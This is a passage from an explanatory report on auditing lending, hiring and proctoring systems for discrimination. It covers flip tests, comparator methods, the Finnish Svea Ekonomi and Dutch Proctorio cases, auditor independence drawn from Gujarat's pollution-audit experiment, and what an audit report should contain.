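The auditor has to correct errors in the file before she tests for discrimination, because a data error can hide a penalty. Suppose the cut-off is 600 points, the system takes 20 points off for being a woman, and the bank has recorded too low a salary. With the wrong salary, the applicant scores 540. Changing her recorded sex to male raises the score to 560, which is still a refusal, so her sex seems not to matter. With the right salary, she scores 590, and the same change raises the score to 610, which is above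 the cut-off. The error and the penalty both contributed to the refusal.

Some systems, notably those that use a language model to read documents, can give different answers to the same application, so a single rerun proves very little. The auditor should choose a number of runs in advance and count the results. Suppose the system approves a woman's application in 30 of 100 runs, and in 70 of 100 when the auditor changes only the applicant's sex. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large (z is about 5.7), so the system does treat her worse because she is a woman.

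Even so, the bank ran her application only once, and it might also have refused her if she had been a man. The system refuses her in 70% of runs as a woman and 30% as a man, so the chance that her sex made the difference is at least (0.70 − 0.30) / 0.70, or 57%. This is the formula from the previous section applied to repeated runs of one file, and this time the result meets the more-likely-than-not standard. Confounding isn't a concern, because the auditor changed only her sex.

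An auditor who switched off the randomness to make the test give the same result each time would be testing a system that the bank didn't use.

### Changing her sex, then the proxies

If the system is stable and changing only the applicant's sex reverses the decision, that is the most direct evidence of direct discrimination an auditor can get. If the score changes but the decision doesn't, the system has still treated the applicant worse, though she may be entitled to less compensation. In 1997 the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that a country may cap compensation at three months' pay for job applicants who would not have got the job even without discrimination.

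If the system doesn't take sex as an input, this test can't find anything, so the auditor instead changes the inputs that reveal sex, such as a title, a first name or membership of a women's sports club, and then the proxies, such as part-time work or a career break. She should change each one separately and then all of them together, because several small penalties may add up to a refusal.

The legal significance of a flip depends on how closely the input is tied to the protected characteristic. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) distinguishes proxy capacity, which is whether an input can stand in for the characteristic, from proxy use, which is whether the system uses it that way. If both are present, the claimant may have a case of direct discrimination, which an organisation can rarely justify. Pregnancy is a clear example, and the Court of Justice has treated refusing to hire a woman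 because she is pregnant as direct sex discrimination since 1990. Many men work part-time, so part-time work is a much weaker proxy for sex, and penalising it normally raises a question of indirect discrimination.

Repayment records can help show whether a lending system is using a factor as a proxy for sex. Suppose part-time workers default more often overall, but part-time women default no more than full-time women, and part-time men no more than full-time men. Part-time work then helps predict default only because part-time workers are more likely to be women. If part-time workers default more often within each sex, the lender has at least the beginning of a justification for using the factor.

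The main danger of these tests is that the altered application may not describe a realistic person. If the auditor changes "woman" to "man" on a file that includes maternity leave, she gets a man on maternity leave. If she changes a 58-year-old's age to 28 and leaves his work history alone, she gets a 28-year-old with 30 years of experience. The system was not trained on such people, so its scores for them may be close to arbitrary. She can avoid this by changing linked inputs together and checking that some real applicants resemble the altered one. But the more inputs she changes, the harder it is to tell which of them changed the decision.

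### The Finnish credit refusal

In the Finnish case against the lender Svea Ekonomi, the tribunal worked out from the scoring method that a man would have got credit if he had belonged to another group. It needed no statistics because his sex, age, language and place of residence were themselves inputs. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* describes him as a Finnish speaker in his thirties from a sparsely populated rural area, who asked the company to justify its July 2015 refusal.

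The system also used the combined effect of these characteristics, according to *Algorithms in credit scoring* by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. On 21 March 2018, the tribunal found direct multiple discrimination, meaning discrimination on several grounds at once. The date comes from the EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*. The company would have to pay the €100,000 fine only if it continued the practice.

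The tribunal objected that the company had judged this man by the groups he belonged to without assessing whether he could pay. Showing that its statistics were accurate, and that men, for instance, really do fall behind on payments more often than women, would not have answered that objection. He didn't have to prove that the figures for men or Finnish speakers were wrong, or that he would have repaid the loan.

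Finland's data protection ombudsman later ordered the company to change how it processed creditworthiness data and to tell the man how the automated decision worked, what part it played in the refusal and what it meant for him. The finding in his case had come almost three years after the refusal.

Equinet reports that the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman called the ruling the first on discrimination in automated lending, but said that the company's procedure was not exceptional. The evidence was unusually good, though, because the tribunal could read a list of the points given to men and women. A lender whose model has learned to penalise part-time work has no such list.

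### An audit of every hiring decision

The software in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* applies the flip test to each decision an employer makes. It scores every candidate twice, once as she is and once with her protected characteristics and their known proxies set to the values of the favoured group. Her education, experience and other qualifications stay the same. The difference between the scores measures how much those characteristics and proxies helped or hurt her. If the scores fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, the software flags the decision. An audit of 10,000 decisions takes 20,000 queries. The auditor doesn't need the code or the training data.

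Jay Barach tested the method on two public datasets. One came from the US census, with an income above $50,000 standing in for success in a job application. The other came from COMPAS, a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, with a low-risk rating as the good outcome. Barach trained a simple scoring model on each and deliberately included the protected characteristics, so the models learned to discriminate. On the 14,653 census records kept for testing, the impact ratio for sex was 0.078, far worse than the invented lender's 0.75.

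An example from the census data shows what an individual might get from such an audit. One woman scored 28.1 and was rejected, but scored 66.3 with the protected inputs reset, enough to advance. The software's explanation attributes 9.8 points of the difference to her sex, 7.2 to age and 4.5 to race. These total 21.5 of the 38 points, leaving more than two-fifths of the difference unexplained, because the explanation comes from a simpler model than the one that scored her. If she contested the rejection, she would do better to cite the two scores than the breakdown.

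In the census data, 8.0% of all decisions flipped, but only 0.9% were rejections that would have turned into successes. Most of the flips were therefore people who had succeeded but would have failed with the "favoured" values, even though those values should raise scores. Age may be the reason. The paper counts people over forty as the disadvantaged group, as US employment law would suggest, but older people tend to earn more, so resetting their age probably lowered their scores. An auditor should check who is favoured in the organisation's own data before choosing the values.

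The paper's most prominent result is a score of 0.963 for detecting biased decisions, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The method defines a biased decision as one that flips in its own test, so this score largely measures the method's consistency with itself. Flagging people only because they belong to a disadvantaged group scored 0.672, and flagging the decisions closest to the cut-off, with no test for bias, scored 0.883.

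The claim about saving reviewers' time has a similar problem. If staff review the 5% of decisions with the biggest change in score, they find 55% of the candidates who lost out, compared with 6% if they choose by group. But the two queries have already identified every rejection that flips, so staff could find all of these candidates by reviewing just those 0.9% of decisions.

Barach also tried measuring bias by how much of the total influence on a score came from protected inputs. This measure did worse than guessing, at 0.265, because it doesn't account for how close a person is to the cut-off. A small penalty can decide a borderline case, while even a large one makes no difference to someone who would have failed anyway.

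Barach then reversed every flagged decision in the census data and measured the group gap again. The impact ratio rose from 0.078 to only 0.449 for sex, and from 0.386 to 0.582 for race. Much of the remaining gap came through education and working hours, which the method treats as merit and leaves unchanged. So a woman may have lost a job because of a neutral rule that disadvantages women, even if the software doesn't flag her rejection. Barach says a flag should lead to human review and is not a legal finding. Barach had no access to any employer's real system, so nobody knows yet how the method performs on one.

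### Comparing her with the most similar applicants

An auditor who can't query the system, or who suspects the staff as much as the software, can look for comparators among past applicants. The idea comes from situation testing, in which two people who differ in one characteristic apply for the same flat or job, and a court hears how each was treated. Researchers adapted it in 2011 to records of past decisions, as Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, explain. The auditor proceeds as follows:

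1. She decides which facts make two applicants similar, such as income, debts and missed payments, and how much weight each one gets.
2. She finds the 20 men and the 20 women most similar to the applicant, without looking at their results.
3. She compares how many people in each set the lender approved.

Suppose the lender approved 14 of the 20 men and 8 of the 20 women. The gap is 30 percentage points, twice the gap across all applicants, and it looks damning. But the standard error is

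√[0.55 × 0.45 × (1/20 + 1/20)] ≈ 0.157,

where 0.55 is the approval rate for all 40 people. Dividing 0.30 by 0.157 gives a z of about 1.9, just short of the usual threshold of 2. That formula is only approximate for such small numbers. An exact calculation shows that luck would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about 11% of the time. The result is suggestive and would justify a closer look, but it doesn't establish that the lender treats women like the applicant worse.

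Even if the gap were certainly real, it wouldn't settle her case. The lender refused 12 of the 20 similar women and 6 of the 20 similar men, so the chance that discrimination caused her refusal would be (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, or exactly 50%. That is much higher than the 27% from the group figures, but "more likely than not" requires more than 50%.

Using more people would reduce the role of luck. With 40 men and 40 women and the same approval rates, z would be about 2.7. However, the fortieth most similar man is less like the applicant than the tenth, and the lender can say that he had a better payment record. The auditor also has to decide how many euros of income make up for one missed payment, and this choice affects who counts as a neighbour. If she tries five ways of measuring similarity and reports the one with the largest gap, the z means very little. She should settle the method before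 she sees any results, and afterwards check whether reasonable alternatives lead to the same conclusion. *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024) develops a way to learn the measure of similarity from the data instead of choosing it by hand. This gives the auditor less freedom to pick a convenient measure, but the data may contain the bias she is looking for.

A gap between neighbours can also have several causes. A fully automated system that ignores sex gives identical applications identical results, so if it approves more of the similar men, they must differ from the women in some small way that affects the result, or in an input that the auditor doesn't have. When staff can overrule the system, the cause may be a loan officer who is more lenient with men. Flip tests on the software can't detect that, so comparing neighbours is most valuable where people and software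 decide together.

It can also expose a problem that a comparison of averages conceals. Among the lender's low-income applicants, men and women had the same approval rate of 35%. Suppose that this rate also holds separately for men who work part-time and men who work full-time, but that the women's results look like this:

| Low-income women | Approved | Women's rate | Men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
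| Part-time | 60 of 300 | 20% | 35% |
| Full-time | 465 of 1,200 | 39% | 35% |
| All | 525 of 1,500 | 35% | 35% |

At the men's rate, 105 of the part-time women would have got a loan, 45 more than did. Among full-time women, 45 more got a loan than would have at the men's rate, so the average gap is zero. The assumption behind the 27% fails here because the lender favours some women and penalises others. According to Lenders, auditors should look for the parts of the data where a system discriminates instead of relying on a single figure for fairness.

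A woman who works part-time and asks for an audit could reasonably object to relying on the average. But comparing the 20 men and 20 women most similar to her probably wouldn't help her either. At these rates, the auditor could expect the lender to have approved about seven of the men and four of the women, a difference that chance could easily explain. The auditor would have to compare the men and women among all part-time applicants, which would be justified if the request had mentioned part-time work. If she found the gap only after trying fifty subgroups, she should confirm it in another year's data.

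### Her file if she were a man

All these tests examine how the lender would treat a man with the same finances as the woman. Alvarez and Ruggieri object that her finances would probably have been different if she had been a man. Employers might have paid her more, and she would then have saved more. Comparing her with men on the same salary ignores any effect her sex had on that salary. Their alternative, counterfactual situation testing, starts from a causal model, a set of equations that describe how sex affects the other facts in the file.

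Suppose the model predicts a salary of €32,000 for a woman of the applicant's age and education, and €44,000 for a similar man. The applicant earns €35,000, which is €3,000 more than the model predicts for her. The auditor assumes this €3,000 reflects her own abilities and luck, and adds it to the prediction for a man, so her male counterpart earns €47,000. If salary affects savings, the auditor recalculates his savings too.

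In Alvarez and Ruggieri's example, a bank refuses a woman with a salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048. Their model gives her a male counterpart with a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852. The auditor then compares the women most similar to her with the men most similar to him. People within each group have similar finances, but the men are better off than the women.

In tests on artificial and real data, the method found more cases of possible discrimination than ordinary situation testing, as expected, because it compares women with richer men. This doesn't show that the extra cases were unlawful. The bank in the example applies the same rule to everyone, and the difference in salary arose before the woman applied. A court hearing a claim of direct discrimination would probably say that a man who earns 45% more is not in a comparable situation. The method fits indirect discrimination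 better, since it shows how a neutral rule about salary passes an existing disadvantage on to a particular woman. The bank could still try to justify the rule.

It also depends heavily on the causal model. The version they use assumes no hidden factor influences both a person's sex or race and her finances, or two of her financial characteristics, and they admit this is difficult to test. There is also no true model to check against. They describe the model as a view of the problem that the people involved have agreed on. In a dispute, though, the bank's expert is unlikely to agree that women's salaries would be €12,000 higher if they were men. The auditor should run the test with each side's model. If the woman's counterpart gets the loan under both, the disagreement doesn't change the result.

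The method compares a group of women similar to the applicant with a group of men similar to her male counterpart, which is useful whatever one thinks of the causal model. An older test, counterfactual fairness, compares only the applicant and her counterpart, and finds no discrimination if both get the same result. But both may be borderline cases. If the bank refuses both, yet approves most men like him and refuses most women like her, their matching results are a coincidence. Comparing the groups reveals this difference in treatment and also shows how uncertain the result is.

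Alvarez and Ruggieri also looked at people with more than one protected characteristic. Suppose the refused woman isn't white. An auditor could test separately for discrimination against women and against non-white people, and count only those applicants for whom both tests show discrimination. In their experiments, this method missed people who were at a disadvantage specifically as non-white women. If an applicant believes she was refused because of the combination, the auditor should compare her with people who differ from her in both characteristics.

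### Robin Pocornie's exams

A Dutch student's complaint about exam software shows how a tribunal uses evidence about a group to reach a finding about one person. Robin Pocornie, who is black, was studying for a master's degree in bioinformatics at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam in 2020 and 2021. Because of the pandemic, she took her exams at home, where a program called Proctorio supervised her. The program had to detect her face through her webcam before she could see the questions.

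According to Pocornie, the software often failed to detect her face. She got messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark", and several times the software shut her out during an exam and she had to log in again. She ended up taking exams with a lamp shining in her face. She suspected that the software worked badly on dark skin, and complained to the university.

The university asked Proctorio, which denied any bias and cited a study by an outside party. Nobody else could check the study. Pocornie took her case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body, with support from a campaign group, the Racism and Technology Center.

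The Institute published an interim opinion on 9 December 2022, and PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022) reproduces its announcement. The Institute accepted that Pocornie had no effective way to examine the software herself, and that Court of Justice case law allows a person in that position to rely on more general data. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) likewise states that a system's lack of transparency can help to shift the burden of proof.

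The general data were academic studies showing that face detection usually performs worse on people with darker skin. Both sides also agreed that the software had sometimes given Pocornie trouble. Together these facts were enough for a presumption of discrimination, the first established before the Institute in a case about an algorithm. EU law deals with the problem of the 27% by letting evidence about a group shift the burden of proof, even when that evidence is too weak to prove what happened to one person.

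The university had not yet done so, because its log data did not sufficiently compare her with other students. The Institute gave it ten weeks to produce better evidence.

The university responded with a statistical analysis, and on 17 October 2023 the Institute ruled that the software had not discriminated against her. Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023) quotes the ruling. The Institute accepted that she had not had more problems than other students. At one exam she took longer to get through the checks and had to restart partway through, but the Institute attributed this to causes such as a poor internet connection or her glasses.

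Proctorio says in its *Response to RTL Nieuws* that Pocornie got into each of her 15 exams within a minute, except for one two-minute delay, and that she told its support staff at the time that her glasses were the problem. Proctorio has an obvious interest in this account, but a record of a conversation from the day of the exam is good evidence.

The comparison with other students is less convincing than it looks, because Pocornie may have already learned to shine a lamp on her face. Her login times would then look normal even if the software was biased, since they would measure how quickly it recognised her with the lamp. Her complaint was that white students didn't need one. The glasses don't rule out discrimination either. The software might detect a light-skinned student in glasses and a dark-skinned student without them, but fail when a student has both dark skin and glasses, in which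 case her skin colour would still have made the difference.

Bits of Freedom's *Monthly update on human rights tech november 2023* (2023) also objects that one of the university's own professors wrote the statistical analysis. The Dutch digital rights group had examined that analysis at the request of the Racism and Technology Center and concluded that it didn't prove the software was free of discrimination. Neither side's experts were independent. The group also criticised the Institute for looking at Pocornie's case in isolation when it could have examined how the software treats people in general. But Pocornie needed both kinds of test, because even a finding that the software fails more often on dark skin wouldn't have told her what caused the delay in her own exam.

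The ruling isn't binding and applies only to her. NL Times' *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color* (2023) reports the Institute's warning that Proctorio or similar software could well discriminate in another situation. The Institute didn't blame the university for failing to check the software for bias beforehand, because the university had to act quickly in the pandemic and had relied on Proctorio's information.

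Pocornie did win on one point, the university's handling of her complaint. The student ombudsman had declined to deal with it, and she had to approach several offices before anyone looked into it. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (2023) reports that the university waited seven months, and that the Institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination. The university apologised and promised to review its complaints procedure.

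An independent auditor with access to the software could have tested Pocornie's claim much more directly. The auditor could have put Pocornie and some light-skinned volunteers in the same room, in front of the same webcam, and counted how often the software failed to detect each of them, with and without the lamp and with and without glasses. Each attempt takes about a minute, so the auditor could have repeated every combination dozens of times in a few days. The test would have required the version of the software from 2020 and 2021, which is another reason for vendors to keep old versions.

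## Choosing an independent auditor and reporting the result

In Robin Pocornie's case, one of the university's own professors wrote the analysis that helped clear the university. The professor may have been honest, but Pocornie had little reason to trust the result. Someone refused a loan has the same problem if the bank chooses and pays the auditor.

### How the audited organisation can influence an audit

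A bank that dislikes this year's report can hire a different auditor next year, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 people who worked under New York City's law on hiring tools, and many of them audited companies they already had a relationship with. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all the audits they could find under that law. In 13 cases they had reports for both 2023 and 2024, and almost all of these employers and vendors had kept the same auditor. That doesn't prove the auditors were lenient, since changing auditors takes time and money.

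Some auditors also sell advice to the companies they audit, and they could lose that work if they write a harsh report. Two of Groves and colleagues' interviewees said that general advice on responsible AI paid better than the audits themselves. In financial auditing, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids auditors to sell certain other services to the companies they audit.

The bank can also get a clean report from an honest auditor by choosing what the audit asks. The invented lender approved men and women equally often within each income band, but its income rule gave women an impact ratio of 0.75. If the contract asks only whether the lender treats women worse than men on similar incomes, the auditor can truthfully answer no without mentioning the ratio. New York's law allows this kind of choice because, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*,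 it doesn't specify whether the audit covers the hiring tool alone or the whole process in which an employer uses it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the guidance on selecting data was so loose that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows that gave "stellar results".

These problems are worse when the company that commissions an audit also decides whether to publish it. If ten banks commission audits and only the five with good results publish them, the public sees a perfect record. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process. Seven sent some documentation and only four sent results, and several blamed confidentiality agreements with clients. Cathy O'Neil, whose consultancy ORCAA audited HireVue, told them that clients wouldn't hire her if she insisted on disclosure. *Auditing a Dutch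 Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes that the law doesn't always require disclosure either.

An auditor can publish its full methods and results and still not be independent. Academics examined the code of pymetrics, a hiring software company, and presented their methods and results at a conference. Other researchers protested when the company marketed the study as a "third-party audit", because pymetrics had paid for it and several pymetrics employees were co-authors.

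### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to reduce these pressures comes from pollution control. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test another arrangement, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

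Their sample was 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put a random half of them (233) under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, compared with the average of about 24,000 that plants under the old rules reported paying.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically within ten days or so.
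- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To measure honesty under the old rules, the researchers sent the same colleges to a sample of the other plants. The auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, and many of the false figures were just below it. The new rules reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

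Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors preferring the new system. Price was part of the problem with the old rules. A proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors who charged 24,000 or less probably didn't take all the measurements.

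Under the old rules, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for an inaccurate report. These safeguards were not enough while the factory still chose and paid the auditor.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the treated plants got all of them. Non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, a factory can still pay privately for a good report. If someone checks but the factory still chooses its auditor, auditors known for leniency still attract clients. The reform also did little about companies that ignored the duty to file an audit, since roughly three in ten plants filed none in a given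 year under either system.

### Safeguards for fairness audits

An office that handles audit requests could copy most of this design. Because no single safeguard is enough, it would keep a list of qualified auditors, exclude anyone who had recently worked for the bank or its vendor, draw a name at random and pay a fee it had set in advance.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Weakness on its own |
|---|---|---|
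| Appointment by a third body | The bank picks a lenient auditor | The bank can still offer her money or later work |
| Fixed fee, paid through that body | Her pay depends on the result, or she cuts corners to offer a low price | She earns the same for careless work |
| Rotation | She grows close to one client | A lenient reputation still wins her the next client |
| Accreditation | Unqualified people carry out audits | It doesn't show how well she did this audit |
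| Re-checks of a sample | She invents figures or skips tests | It deters nobody if a bad result has no consequences |
| Liability for false reports | She signs a report she knows to be false | She may avoid any firm conclusion |

The re-checks are the hardest part to transfer because fairness, unlike pollution, has no agreed measure. Two engineers who sample the same outlet on the same day should get nearly the same reading, and the law sets the limit. But two honest auditors of the invented lender could report a 15-point gap or no gap, depending on whether they held income constant. A bonus for agreeing with the re-check would reward auditors for using the most common method, even where it doesn't suit the complaint.

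The office should check the auditor's choices separately from her arithmetic. Before seeing the first report, a second auditor writes down which groups, outcome and controls she would have chosen. She then repeats the first auditor's analysis using the original records from the bank, because a file prepared by the first auditor might leave out awkward cases. The numbers should match exactly, because last year's loan decisions don't change. This makes a fairness audit easier to check than an audit of a factory, whose emissions vary from day to day. If the second auditor would have made different choices, the office can publish both analyses, but it shouldn't cut anyone's fee over a reasonable disagreement.

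Liability rules must also distinguish misconduct from mistaken judgement. An auditor who invents figures, or vouches for data she never looked at, should lose her accreditation and compensate the people she harmed. But if she were liable for every judgement that later proved wrong, she would protect herself by calling every result inconclusive.

The factories cut their pollution because Gujarat's regulator punished plants that greatly exceeded the limits. A truthful report on a lender may change nothing if it can't lead to a penalty or an order, a weakness that New York's bias audits share.

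### What algorithm auditors report about their work

Costanza-Chock and colleagues identified 438 people in or around algorithm auditing for their survey and received 152 responses, 56 of them from people who had worked on an audit. Of the 43 auditors who answered a question about unmet needs, 65% lacked a commitment from the client to fix problems within a set time. Most auditors (80%) had recommended changes that the client never made. Only 7% used a standardised framework and tools, so two audits of the same system might have little in common.

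The survey also suggests a trade-off between independence and access. No in-house auditor reported lacking the necessary data or technical access, but 58% of contracted auditors and half of the fully independent ones did. The last figure is uncertain because only 11 respondents had done fully independent audits. Most respondents lived in the United States, and the survey took place before New York began enforcing its law.

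Most respondents wanted the law to require audits (95%) and disclosure of at least the main results (82%). They were much less keen on accreditation, which 75 of them ranked last among 13 regulatory measures. Costanza-Chock and colleagues think accreditation could become a rubber stamp or exclude the journalists and campaigners who have exposed some of the worst systems, but they still recommend considering it. Publishing audits doesn't seem to harm an auditor's reputation, since every auditor whom several respondents named as "best in class" had published at least one.

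Groves and colleagues did their interviews in the second half of 2023, just after New York began enforcing its law. Their interviewees disagreed about what an auditor is. Some calculated the required statistics, some prepared companies for an audit, some advised on how to reduce bias, and some certified that others had audited properly. Two refused to call themselves auditors because they gave clients advice. According to the interviews, some employers had used another department of their own company as the auditor, reasoning that it counted as independent.

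The data were often poor as well. One client had no records of applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the US population is about half female. Auditors also had trouble getting data from vendors, who have no duties under the law. Groves and colleagues got 16 interviews from 42 invitations, and the big management consultancies weren't doing these audits at the time, so the findings may not reflect how larger firms behave.

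Larger firms will probably matter more in future. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024), a study of EU and UK laws on online platforms, warns that traditional audit firms could reduce new research methods to standard routines, or lose them in a chain of subcontractors working to tight deadlines. A large firm may also sell other services to the bank, which makes a list of excluded auditors more necessary.

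### Standards and accreditation since 2025

In 2022, an internal auditor at a social media company told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that there were "literally no standards", but several now exist. ISO (2025), the international standards organisation, published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, its standard for managing AI. An accreditation body checks the certifier, which in turn checks the company. *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the firm had been accredited to do this kind of work. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that in October the US accountants' body AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched a certification that reviews the business risks of AI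 systems and agents.

These schemes should make auditors more competent and their work easier to compare, but they don't answer the borrower's question. A certificate for managing AI shows that a bank has procedures for handling risk. The bank could follow them all and still refuse women because of an income rule it can't justify. A review of business risk starts from what might harm the company, and a discriminatory refusal that nobody discovers may not harm it. The bank also normally chooses and pays its certifier, as the factories in Gujarat chose and paid their certified auditors.

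Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors under the White House's voluntary accord with AI companies. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain if accreditation became compulsory, but her question is fair. Groves and colleagues suggest an oversight body for algorithm auditors, modelled on the US body that supervises auditors of listed companies. The US body decides who may audit, investigates bad work and imposes fines.

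*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* shows what a standard for one law might look like. It turns New York's requirements into criteria that an auditor can use to reach a conclusion, and argues that mathematical measures alone can't capture the effects of bias. A standard for request-triggered audits would also need criteria for individual cases, such as whether the auditor corrected the applicant's data before testing for discrimination.

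An office could also accredit auditors by testing them. It could give each candidate records from several fictional lenders, some of which discriminate, and leave out a few important inputs. Candidates would qualify if they found the discrimination, noticed the missing inputs and didn't accuse the innocent lenders. Journalists and campaigners could then join the list of accredited auditors without an expensive certificate.

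### False assurance

Some critics argue that a bad audit is worse than none. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses the term "audit-washing" for when a company gets credit for passing an audit that didn't really test it. The US Federal Trade Commission often requires companies that have violated people's privacy to get an outside assessment. Google's assessment suggested perfect compliance, although courts in the same period ruled against the company in cases suggesting it had broken wiretapping laws. Such assessments measure a company against its own goals, so a company with modest goals can do very well.

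The New York audits include similar cases. One auditor declared that hiring tools had "passed" even when the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed anyone. Other audits used test data instead of data from real applicants, sometimes with scores from a random number generator. Such an audit leaves a refused applicant worse off, because the employer can cite it against her and a regulator may stop investigating.

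However, even an audit that the employer pays for can produce inconvenient evidence. In the New York collection, 53% of the audits reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8, and one of Groves and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that such reports can support a lawsuit or regulatory action. The German Marshall Fund itself wants better audits with clear standards, rather than fewer audits. Without such audits, people have only the company's word. The Gujarat experiment shows that auditors who misreport under one set of incentives can report much more truthfully under another.

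The charge is therefore strong against audits that the company controls, and weaker against those that a public office commissions and re-checks. But independence doesn't guarantee change. In 2018 Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit, and the auditors published a scathing 89-page report in July 2020. The company promised to adopt more of their proposals, though not all. The audit reassured hardly anyone, but it also had no means of making the company go further.

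An honest, independent auditor can still mislead people if they read more into a clean result than she tested.

### What the report should contain

A borrower, a judge or another auditor should be able to find the following in the report:

- the question the borrower asked, and the legal claim the auditor tested;
- who appointed and paid the auditor, and any earlier work she did for the bank or vendor;
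- the version of the system, its cut-off and the dates when the bank used it;
- where the data came from, which period and how many people they cover, and what is missing;
- the measures, why the auditor chose them and what reasonable alternatives would have given;
- the uncertainty, including the smallest gap she could have detected;
- her conclusion, the rule by which she reached it and a plain answer to the borrower.

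Much of this was missing in New York. In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the date when the employer first used the tool, and in 62% they couldn't find the type of job. Without version numbers, they often couldn't tell whether a change between 2023 and 2024 came from the software or the applicants. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so the audit on an employer's website may contain little or none of that employer's data.

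Missing information about applicants can change the conclusion. Suppose an employer's tool selects 50% of men and 160 of 400 women (40%), an impact ratio of 0.8. Another 100 applicants didn't give their sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how far the rate could move if all the unknown applicants belonged to one group:

selected / (applied + unknown) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + unknown) / (applied + unknown).

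If all 100 unknown applicants were women and the tool rejected them all, it selected 160 of 500 women, or 32%. If it accepted them all, it selected 260 of 500, or 52%. With the men's rate held at 50%, the impact ratio could range from 0.64 to 1.04. The extremes are unlikely, but the report should give the range as well as the 0.8. When Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the New York audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8, compared with 28% under the milder assumption that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones.

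The plain answer should come first, in a letter to the borrower that she can understand without reading the rest. For a low-income woman refused by the invented lender, it might read:

> We ran your application again with your sex and first name changed, and the lender still refused it. We found no sign that the lender marks applicants down for being women. It does approve women less often than men because of its income rule, and that rule counted against you. The lender has until 1 March to justify the rule. Until then, we can't tell you whether the refusal was lawful.

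Before publication, the bank should get a short period to correct factual errors and write a response for the report. It shouldn't be able to change the conclusion or delay the release.

### Four possible conclusions

An auditor can find discrimination, find none after a proper search, be unable to reach a conclusion, or be refused access. She may reach different conclusions about different claims in the same audit.

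If the auditor finds discrimination, she should state whether she found it in the system, in the borrower's own case or in both. For a claim of indirect discrimination, she must examine the bank's justification before she reports a finding. The bank should then decide the application again without the unlawful factor, repair the system and reconsider everyone else it refused for the same reason. A regulator or court still decides on penalties and compensation.

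**Not found, with adequate power.** Before the audit, the office should decide the smallest gap that would matter, say three percentage points. At the invented lender, the audit found no gap within the income bands. With 10,000 applicants, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true gaps that fit the data) runs from about 2.4 points in women's favour to 2.4 points against them. This excludes a three-point gap against women, so the auditor can report that she looked for direct discrimination of that size on average and didn't find it. The office can close this part of the case, although the income rule still needs a justification. The office should reopen this part if the bank changes the system or new evidence appears. The bank may cite the result only if it also states the claim tested, the system version and the date.

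The result would be **inconclusive** if the lender had only a hundredth as many applicants, because the same interval would extend about 24 points on each side. To exclude a three-point gap, the auditor would need more than 60 times as many people, and a small lender may never have that many. She could combine data from other lenders that use the same model, or rely on rerunning the borrower's own application. The office should set a date for another review, tell the borrower what evidence would settle the question, and order the bank to keep its records. The bank must not describe the result as a clearance.

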